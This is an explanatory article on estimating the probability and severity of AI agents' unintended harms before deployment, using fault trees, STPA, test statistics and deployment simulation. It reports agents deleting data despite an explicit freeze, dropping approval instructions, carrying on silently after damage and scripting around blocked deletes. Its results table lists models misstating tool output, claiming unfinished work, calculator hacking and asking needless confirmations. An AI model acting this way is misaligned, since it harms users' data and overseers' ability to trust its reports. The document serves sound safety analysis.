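# Estimating the probability and severity of unintended consequences before an AI agent is deployed, and choosing safeguards from the estimate

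## What is being estimated, and why agents are harder to assess

Estimating the unintended harm an AI agent might do is a form of risk assessment. Before deployment, the agent's developer or a prospective user tries to work out what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be, then chooses safeguards based on that estimate. Nuclear and aviation engineers have assessed risks this way for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

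An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with little human direction. Definitions vary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists only common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues doubt that a sharp line exists and treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can pursue harder goals, work in more complicated surroundings, cope better with surprises and run longer without human help.

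Most current agents consist of a language model and a program around it, called the harness. The model reads the task and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next move. Each round is called a step. A session can run to hundreds of steps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of what coding agents do to their users' files.

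Suppose a company has an agent maintain its servers by installing updates, freeing disk space and moving old files. The agent does 20,000 tasks a year of 50 steps each, or a million steps. The harm in question is that it deletes data nobody asked it to delete. The company and its figures are invented for illustration, but real agents have caused this harm. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, and among the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

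### Risk as three questions

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years and gave up, as Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled. The definition that Kaplan himself preferred came from the society's own journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can happen, how likely is it, and if it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

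R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, a stated chain of events that ends in a harm. In one possible scenario for the server agent, a disk fills up, the agent looks for something to delete, mistakes a folder of customer records for a leftover because nobody has opened it in two years, and deletes it on a night when the backup has failed. The probability pᵢ is the chance that the scenario happens in a stated unit, such as one step, task or year. The severity xᵢ is how bad the harm is if it happens, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

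A hazard is a property of the agent or its setting that could lead to harm, such as permission to delete anything on the machine. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and very small in a liner. The liner is a safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. Kaplan and Garrick wrote the relation as risk = hazard / safeguards. The formula is not suitable for calculation, but it shows that more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, though never zero. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

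Several parties can apply safeguards. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the firm running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the agent from spending money, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

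People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". A loss of $1,000 every year and a loss of $1 million once in a thousand years have the same product, but a company that can budget for the first may go bankrupt from the second. Multiplying hides this difference, which a person choosing safeguards needs to see.

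The unit of probability needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose, as an illustration, that the server agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making an unwanted deletion at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance of at least one unwanted deletion is then about one in 20,000 per task and about 63% over a year. All three figures describe the same agent, so someone could make the risk look smaller or larger by choosing which one to report.

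Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. How often the server agent deletes the wrong thing is a frequency, which could be measured by running the agent for long enough. Before release nobody has measured it, so the estimate should be a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick put that distribution inside the triplet in place of the single pᵢ. Two agents may have the same estimated frequency, one after 100,000 test tasks and the other after 100, but a company should not treat them alike, because the second estimate is much less certain.

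The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, said that the scenarios its analysts had missed worried them more than the ones on the list. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analyses of every alternative to building reactors have the same gap. They also proposed adding an "other" category to the list, assigning it a probability, and using the fact that no scenario in that category has happened yet as evidence about that probability. This evidence carries some weight for a type of machine that has operated for decades, but very little for an agent built on a model released last month.

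### What counts as unintended

An unintended consequence is a harmful result of an agent's actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted. It can still be foreseen. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. A crash would then be unintended but not surprising. Much of the work of assessment is anticipating harms that nobody had foreseen.

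So a harm the company foresees is still unintended unless the company has accepted the harm itself. If the company knows that each update takes a server offline for a minute and goes ahead, it has accepted the lost minute, which belongs with the other downsides of the maintenance. If it knows that the agent might delete customer records and deploys it anyway, it has accepted only the risk of losing them, so the loss would still be unintended.

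Misuse differs from unintended consequences because somebody wants the harm. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, is harder to classify. Neither the developer nor the user wants the result, so a literal reading of the definition would include it. But an attacker chooses the moment and adapts to the defences, so a failure rate from ordinary tasks is a poor guide to the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls analysis that includes an adversary "threat modelling". Accidents are a large subject even without attacks. Zhong and colleagues found a wrong action by the model among the causes in 130 of their 290 reports, and prompt injection in 21.

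An agent that does what it was told by means the user would have forbidden is harder to classify. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to set up a restricted account on a machine that people log into remotely. It switched on password logins for the whole system, which weakened the security of every other account. The user had asked for a change to the login settings and had never said to leave other people's settings alone. Jones and colleagues count this as unintended because an instruction is always an imperfect proxy for what the user wants. Nobody can write down every constraint, and having to would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in plain language.

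Someone then has to judge what the user would have wanted. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended if the user did not explicitly request it, a careful and competent agent could have finished the task without it, it violates a normal expectation about safety or context, and it resulted from a plausible misreading or an excessive use of delegated control. The password logins meet all four conditions, including the second, because the agent could have confined its change to the one account.

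The second condition is hard to apply in some cases. Suppose an engineer tells the server agent to free 200 gigabytes by noon, and the customer archive is the only thing that large. No agent could do the job without deleting the archive, so the deletion does not meet the condition, even though the engineer would have said no if asked. It seems better to count the deletion as an unintended consequence anyway, because nobody wanted it and a careful agent would have stopped to ask.

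Jones and colleagues leave out plain blunders, such as an agent meaning to click Save and hitting Delete, because the agent has understood its user and a more capable model will presumably stop making such mistakes. That is sensible for research on whether agents respect intent, but an estimate of lost data should include blunders, since the data is lost whether or not the agent understood the request. Zhong and colleagues record an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde on the command line stands for that directory.

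### The cycle of assessment

Kaplan advised starting with a clear description of the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right. For the server agent, that means writing down which tasks it will do, on which machines, with which commands. The analyst then lists the ways events could depart from that plan, using methods such as fault trees, which work backwards from a harm to its possible causes, and estimates a probability and a severity for each. Touzet and colleagues argue that neither listing nor estimating is useful alone, because estimates made without scenarios give an incomplete account of the risk, and trade-offs can't be settled without numbers. They object that most published estimates for AI measure what a model is capable of. Capability is an input to a risk estimate, but measuring it doesn't give the likelihood or amount of harm.

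The next step is to compare the result with a standard. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that came out of a conference of AI scientists from 11 countries, describes assessment as a way to rank risks and to find out whether any of them crosses a threshold that requires action. A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which the developer may not deploy the system without changes. Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to using a threshold alone, because in their view a risk is acceptable only in return for some benefit, and even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

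If the server agent fails the comparison, the company chooses safeguards and estimates again. People tend to skip this second estimate, but it matters because a safeguard may reduce risk less than expected. For example, a company might require approval before each command, but Zhong and colleagues note that users who see too many prompts end up approving everything blindly. If the residual risk passes, the company deploys the agent and compares its forecast with what happens. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, since nobody can foresee every risk of a system that keeps encountering new conditions. The company uses the monitoring results in its next round of estimates.

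### What agency changes

None of this is specific to AI, and people can apply it to a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that humans have fewer chances to intervene, so a failure can do more harm. A person can read a chatbot's bad command and decline to run it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that an agent's user instead exercises control by setting constraints beforehand or stopping the system once unwanted behaviour has begun.

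The most obvious difficulty is the length of agents' tasks. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault in one step per thousand spoils nearly 5% of 50-step tasks. Shavit and colleagues noted early on that rare errors compound over long sequences. The formula may underestimate the risk, because steps are not independent. When a session grows long, the harness often summarises the earlier part to save room, and instructions can drop out. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, purged the emails of the safety director at Meta Superintelligence. By the director's account, the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost the instruction to wait for approval. Zhong and colleagues found lost instructions of this kind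 in 28 reports. An estimate based on short test tasks would miss this problem.

An agent's risk also depends on its tools. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the freedom it has in deciding how to act. A server agent that can only read files cannot delete one, however poor its judgement. Telling an agent not to act is a much weaker safeguard than removing the tool. Replit's coding agent was under an explicit freeze on code and actions when it ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted a production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies this case under unfollowed constraints. Blocking particular commands is also unreliable, since an agent that cannot use the usual delete command can delete the file from a Python script. Zhong and colleagues attributed failures at least partly to the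 harness in 218 of their 290 reports and to the model in 168, with many reports counted under both. The same model can therefore carry quite different risks at two companies, so the developer's estimate for the model is not enough for either.

Agents also work in open-ended settings. Every company's servers hold different folders, and no test suite contains them all. Instructions vary too, and small differences in wording matter. Jones and colleagues automatically reworded ordinary computer tasks, keeping them harmless and realistic, until an agent did something unsafe. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, this succeeded from up to 72.5% of their starting points in operating-system tasks. Because they were deliberately searching for unsafe behavior, the figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. But it does suggest that safe behavior on one wording of a task is weak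 evidence of safe behavior on another.

Some actions cannot be undone. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss, total or partial, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, which makes it harder for anyone to step in early. These shares come from incidents that people chose to report, so painful ones are probably over-represented. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so the 290 reports provide a lot of information about how deletions happen but almost none about how often.

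Finally, an agent may interact with other agents, and errors can spread and grow as they pass between them. For example, a second agent at the same company might have the job of deleting any backup whose original no longer exists. If the maintenance agent deletes an original by mistake, the second agent will do its job correctly and delete the backup too. An assessor who examined each agent separately would have found nothing wrong with the second agent.

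## Listing what could go wrong

Nobody can estimate the probability or severity of a scenario they haven't thought of. If the company in the example asked its engineers to write down whatever worries them, they would mostly list accidents they had read about recently. Safety engineers have more methodical approaches, which differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from a harm, a first failure, a component or a command.

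### Fault trees and event trees

An analyst building a fault tree starts from a harm, the "top event", and works backwards through its causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur, while any one is enough under an OR gate. An event tree runs forwards from a first failure. It branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works, and every path ends in an outcome. Analysts often combine the two, as Touzet and colleagues describe, using an event tree for the sequence of events and fault trees to work out how each safeguard could fail.

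NASA and aircraft manufacturers had fault-tree tools by 1971, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed using them on a whole reactor, which has thousands of safety components. He believed that adding up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures would give a meaningful estimate of the overall risk. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, found this persuasive but wondered whether they dared to try it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The resulting study, published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Critics attacked it so fiercely that the NRC disavowed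 its executive summary, and the work was headed for irrelevance until a major reactor accident revived interest in it. The approach is now called probabilistic risk assessment and plays a major role in how the NRC regulates reactors.

Here is a small fault tree for the server agent. It includes the second agent from the previous section, which deletes any backup whose original no longer exists.

- The customer records are gone for good (AND)
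  - A. The server agent deletes the folder (OR)
    - It takes the folder for a leftover, because nobody has opened it in two years
    - It gets a path wrong, and the command covers more than the task required
    - The harness has summarised a long session and dropped the instruction to leave the folder alone
  - B. No backup survives (OR)
    - B₁. The nightly backup failed
    - B₂. The clean-up agent deletes the backup

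A fault tree is mainly useful for finding minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. Without the clean-up agent, every cut set here has two members, a reason for the deletion and a failed backup, so a company with reliable backups would be fairly safe. But the clean-up agent deletes the backup whenever the original disappears, so B₂ follows from A. The top event "A AND (B₁ OR B₂)" becomes "A AND (B₁ OR A)", which is logically equivalent to A. One mistake by the server agent is now enough to cause the top event, unless somebody restores the folder before the clean-up agent's next run. The backup still protects the company from a broken disk, but does little to protect it from its own agent.

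An event tree for the same accident would begin when the server agent issues the deletion. The first branch is whether the agent's permissions block the command. If they don't, the second is whether an engineer notices in time to restore the folder. If nobody notices, the third is whether there is another copy that the clean-up agent can't reach. Depending on the path, the company loses nothing, an afternoon of work, or the records.

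In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst writes down how each component could fail, why, what the effect would be and what might prevent it. An extended version ranks the failures, often with a score that combines their severity, frequency and likelihood of being detected. For the server agent, the entry for the harness is easy to write. Its summariser could drop an instruction to get approval, the agent would go ahead without it, and nobody would notice until the files were gone.

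The row for the model is much harder to fill in. A pump can fail in a handful of ways, but a language model can write any command, so its failure modes include almost any mistake that can be made on a server. The analyst also can't split the model into smaller parts and examine those. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the model with a power grid, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. Despite interpretability research, nobody can do this for a neural network.

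### Accidents in which nothing fails

The clean-up agent never malfunctions, so someone listing broken parts would have left it out of the fault tree. The analyst included it only because they already knew it was dangerous.

Accidents in which every component works as designed are common enough to have their own method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental-car company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices and disabled the cars. The whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods miss such accidents because they assume each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system.

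*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the four steps of STPA. The analyst defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and then works out how each unsafe command could come about.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest starting by listing everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, then asking what each of them values and turning each value into a possible loss. In their example, a user of a calendar agent books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent successfully moves the meeting but, without any attacker involved, reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

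The same exercise identifies a new loss for the server agent, the loss of customers' privacy. Customers never use the agent, but it can harm them without deleting anything if it moves old files to a disk that the whole company can read. The fault tree could not have shown this because its top event was the loss of the records.

According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in four ways. It can be missing when the system needs it, or harmful when given. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order. A continuous command can also stop too soon or last too long. The table applies these categories to three commands at the company, one of which comes from a person.

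| Command | Missing | Given | Wrong time or order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server agent deletes a folder | The disk fills up and the database stops saving orders | The folder holds live customer records | The agent has not finished copying the files to the new disk | The deletion stops halfway, and the remaining files are useless without the rest |
| Engineer approves a command | Nobody answers, and an urgent security update waits for days | The engineer approves the fortieth request of the day without reading it | Approval arrives after the contents of the folder have changed | Approval meant for one task stays in force for later ones |
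| Clean-up agent deletes a backup | Old backups fill the disk, and tonight's backup fails | The original disappeared by mistake | The backup goes before anyone notices the loss | The run continues while engineers are restoring files |

An entry should also name the hazard the command leads to and the context that makes the command unsafe. The context matters because engineers would never build in a command that was unsafe in every situation. The analyst includes an entry even if a safeguard already exists, because the method requires assuming the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work.

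The last step is to ask what might cause each failure on the list. The server agent might delete live records because it can see when someone last opened a folder but not what the folder is for. The company could fix this feedback problem without changing the model.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees and other traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found the cause. However, Leveson and Thomas are two of the method's pioneers, and their handbook deliberately leaves out most references.

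The lists also grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system in which five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 ways for them to occur. The server agent can type anything into a command line, so "deletes a folder" in the table already covers many different commands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through a similar checklist. That saves labour, but a model may well overlook the same things as an agent built on it.

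STPA also doesn't show which entries matter most. Leveson and Thomas say that software and people don't fail at random the way a worn valve does, so probabilities don't suit their failures. But a company with 320 scenarios and a limited budget still has to rank them.

### A framework adapted to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues tried to combine listing and estimating in one procedure for general-purpose AI. The assessors first record what the system is, which safeguards it has, what period the assessment covers and how deep it will go. They then work through a catalogue of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

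- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning a move of files between disks.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as how backup software works.
- Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, including its tools and permissions.
- Impact domains are where harm could land: on individuals, on society or on the natural world.

In bottleneck analysis, the assessors imagine each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for the system, holding everything else fixed. For the server agent's permissions, they might imagine that it could also write to the backup server. The agent's judgement would be no worse, but one bad command could now destroy both copies. In a deeper assessment, they also consider pairs of aspects, since two that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

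The assessors look for hazards from competence as well as incompetence. An agent might wipe a home directory through incompetence, by misreading "~", but writing a script to get around a blocked delete command takes competence, and a more capable model might do it more often. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and think existing tests are better at catching plain errors. The two can also combine. For example, the server agent might be very good at getting around obstacles but poor at understanding why someone put them there.

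Next, the assessors turn each hazard into a pathway, a chain of steps from an aspect of the system to a harm. They trace pathways forwards, with tools such as event trees, and backwards, with tools such as fault trees. The direction affects what they find. They will soon reach lost records if they work forwards from the permission to delete, but working backwards from a leak of customers' bank details may lead them to the permission to move files, which looked harmless. They can also consider how a harm might spread. If a thousand companies run the same agent, an update that makes it misjudge old folders could make all of them lose data in the same week.

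Only then do they estimate. Severity goes into one of six bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Likelihood goes into one of nine, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because an exact figure for something that has never happened would be false precision. To place a pathway in a band, the assessors break it into steps and multiply the chance of each step given the ones before it. For the lost records, this means:

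P(records lost) = P(agent deletes the folder) × P(no backup survives, given that it does)

The words "given that it does" are essential. The backup almost certainly survives an ordinary night, but it probably doesn't survive after a deletion by the server agent, because the clean-up agent will remove it. An assessor who used the backup's ordinary failure rate would place the pathway several bands too low. Bayesian networks, explained in a later section, can track many such dependencies at once.

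If several people do the assessment, they estimate separately, compare their reasoning where they differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. A fixed table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The results are a report card showing the highest level for each group of aspects, a grid that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, and a log of the reasoning behind them.

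Using the highest level prevents mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, as they would in an average. But ten separate ways to lose the records get the same grade as one. A reader who looks only at the report card will miss this difference, so the grid is important too.

When it was published, the tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests. Experts from other high-risk industries liked the two-way tracing and the attention to competence. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not reproduce each other's estimates exactly. They report no trial in which people found more scenarios with the framework than without it. A company would want that evidence most before spending weeks on the framework.

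### Can anyone write the list?

Each of these methods relies on people thinking of the scenarios. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, object that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify and specify failures in advance. This works for a reactor, which has well-understood parts and operating limits, but fits a language model poorly, because the model works in open-ended surroundings and its errors can look like correct output. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Doshi and colleagues consider only narrow agents, because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones. The server agent falls between narrow and general-purpose agents, because it has a narrow job but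 a very general tool.

An incomplete list biases the estimate in a known direction:

P(at least one listed scenario happens) ≤ P(at least one scenario happens)

Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards or find the most dangerous pathway, but it can't show that the risk is below a threshold, which is often what the company wants to know. Even the lower bound holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high.

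The objection is weaker for harms than for causes. Only a few things can happen to the customer records. Someone can lose, alter or leak them, or make them unavailable. A company can write that list in a minute and probably get it nearly complete. It can then count deletions in testing, or block them, without knowing every reason the agent might delete a record. This works less well for an agent that can also send email, spend money and publish code, because the list of harms gets long too.

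A systematic search should find more of the causes. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from other industries for use on catastrophic AI risks. They strongly recommend taxonomies of risk, and they suspect that fault and event trees are too simple on their own. A taxonomy reminds people of risks they know about but would have forgotten, such as those to the privacy of customers who never interact with the agent. It helps much less with a kind of failure that nobody has seen. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the most detailed levels of their catalogue give examples, not a complete set, and that assessors may fix on those examples. They also say that their framework cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns.

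Another approach is an open-ended audit, which starts without a list. Reviewers go through what a new model did on many tasks and flag anything strange. An audit like this would have found "calculator hacking", a misbehaviour of an OpenAI model that the next section describes. Wisakanto and colleagues say that most audits cover only a few kinds of threat, and an open-ended audit avoids this problem.

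A reviewed sample can still miss rare behaviour. If the server agent makes an unwanted deletion once in a million steps, a sample of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of containing one. The reviewer also has to recognise that the deletion was unwanted. In a log, deleting a folder that nobody has opened in two years looks like routine cleanup, and only someone who knows what the folder contained would object.

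Assessors can draw scenarios from records of past incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives categories of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,200, and checks the categories against a random sample of 200. Three of the categories cover unintentional harm: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended in a setting that doesn't suit it.

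One of the oversight cases should worry any company that relies on approvals, because human reviewers failed to correct faulty software. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test for someone else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, an obvious sign that something was wrong. Reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. This case is a reason to add a scenario in which the engineer reads the server agent's request carefully and still believes a bad reason for a deletion.

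Incident records also have gaps. The database depends on journalists, so it has too many striking cases and, Hoffmann suspects, too few integration harms. It also misses harms that don't happen as a single event. For example, nobody will file an incident report if the company's engineers gradually forget how to restore a server because the agent always does it. Nor can records include failures that will first appear with the next model. Jackson and colleagues add that many records lack detail about which tools or capabilities the AI system used, which an assessor needs to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

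Even a company that does all of this could miss behaviour that is new, rare and easy to mistake for ordinary work. Leaving such behaviour off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. With Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the company can at least assign a probability to whatever it missed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for the same reason.

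## Measuring how often an agent misbehaves before release

Once a company has listed the ways its agent could cause harm, it can try to measure how often each one happens. It can measure common failures mostly by running the agent and counting them. A failure that happens once in tens of thousands of tasks takes more ingenuity to measure, and the estimate depends heavily on what the company assumes about how the agent will be used.

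### Per step, per task and per year

Let h be the chance that the server agent makes an unwanted deletion at a single step. If the steps are independent, it gets through T of them safely with probability (1 − h)ᵀ, which gives the compounding formula from the first section:

P(at least one unwanted deletion in T steps) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

When h is small, (1 − h)ᵀ is very close to e^(−hT), so the chance of at least one deletion depends almost entirely on hT, the expected number of deletions. With h at one in a million, hT is 0.00005 for a task and 1 for a year, which gives the earlier figures of one in 20,000 and 63%. To reduce the yearly chance to 1%, the company would need an agent that errs about once in 100 million steps.

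The yearly probability stops being useful as it nears 100%. An agent that averages five unwanted deletions a year has a 99% chance of making at least one, and an agent that averages fifty has a barely higher chance. A company should also report the expected number of deletions, which shows the difference between the two agents.

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) illustrate the choice of unit with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case rain by evening is almost certain. They worry that firms will choose whichever reading suits them, which they call "risk hacking", and recommend requiring estimates under several readings.

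The formula also assumes that every customer faces the same h, so it can misstate an individual customer's risk even when the average is accurate. Suppose the agent only makes this mistake on servers with one unusual folder layout, which a tenth of customers have. If the average over all customers is still one in a million steps, customers with that layout face one in 100,000 and can expect ten deletions a year, while the rest will have none. About 10% of customers will lose something during the year, compared with 63% if the risk were evenly spread.

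### What a clean test run can show

Suppose the company runs the agent on 3,000 test tasks and sees no unwanted deletions. If the true rate is q per task, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. By convention, statisticians rule out any q that would make the result less than 5% likely. For n tasks, solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three.

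If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a mistaken deletion, the test rules out only deletion rates above 0.1% per task. At 20,000 tasks a year, that still allows 20 deletions. Counting the 150,000 steps in those tasks makes the test sound more impressive, but the limit is still 20 deletions a year.

Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 20,000 takes 60,000 tasks without a deletion, which is three years' work for this agent. An agent with a true rate of exactly one in 20,000 would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and an agent with a tenth of that rate would pass about 74% of the time. If one deletion happens during the test, the company needs about 95,000 tasks in all to support the same claim.

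There is also the matter of what to report after a clean run. The observed rate is zero, and as Gasiola and colleagues point out, a firm that reports it has a reason to collect as little data as possible. A common alternative adds half an event to the count:

estimated rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

where K is the number of events in N trials. For 3,000 clean tasks this gives about one in 6,000, or three deletions a year. That is a sensible best guess, and 20 a year is the cautious upper limit. A company choosing safeguards needs both, because the gap between them shows how little 3,000 tasks can settle.

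All of this assumes that the test tasks resemble the future ones, that they differ enough from one another to count separately, and that reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers recognise only half of the unwanted deletions, the upper limit doubles to 40 a year. A thousand rewordings of one task provide much less evidence than a thousand different tasks.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

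Developers often fill safety tests with difficult or hostile prompts to provoke failures, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers not to treat error rates on its hardest prompts as typical.

Deployment simulation is an attempt to measure ordinary use directly. The developer replays past real conversations or tasks with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. OpenAI published a study of the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

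1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and has a model grade the replies. The share that shows a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
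5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

Because the sample comes from real use, common requests appear in it more often than unusual ones, and developers don't have to guess which prompts will cause trouble. They still need a large enough sample and an auditor good enough to spot the problems in it.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned. They left out business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results are about a chatbot with some tools and are indirect evidence for something like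 the server agent.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers could compare those tests with the simulation for nine kinds of forbidden content in each of three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. The models' failure rate on those test prompts was 0.0% every time, so the tests did not detect the changes in real use, one of which was an 18-fold rise. The gap was narrower over all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 and the older tests in 16.

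The predicted rates were also often fairly close. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors roughly ten times larger.

But there is an even cheaper way to forecast, which is to assume that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as it was with the old one. For GPT-5.4, the only model with forecasts that the team fixed before seeing the outcomes, the simulation did no better overall than this rule. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast f with

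−[K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)]

where K of the N sampled replies turned out to show the behaviour. Lower is better. On average the score is lowest for the true rate, and it rises steeply for a forecaster who calls something nearly impossible that then happens regularly. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

The table gives five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

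| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work it has not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |

The first two rows nearly cancel out in the overall score. The simulation correctly forecast that false accounts of tool use would triple, which the no-change rule missed by definition, but it also forecast a large fall in made-up facts that didn't happen. A company deciding on a release would probably care more about the first result, because it most needs warning of sudden rises. The simulation came closer than the no-change rule for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at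 least 1.5, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. A developer can't rely on the simulation only where it does well, because nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

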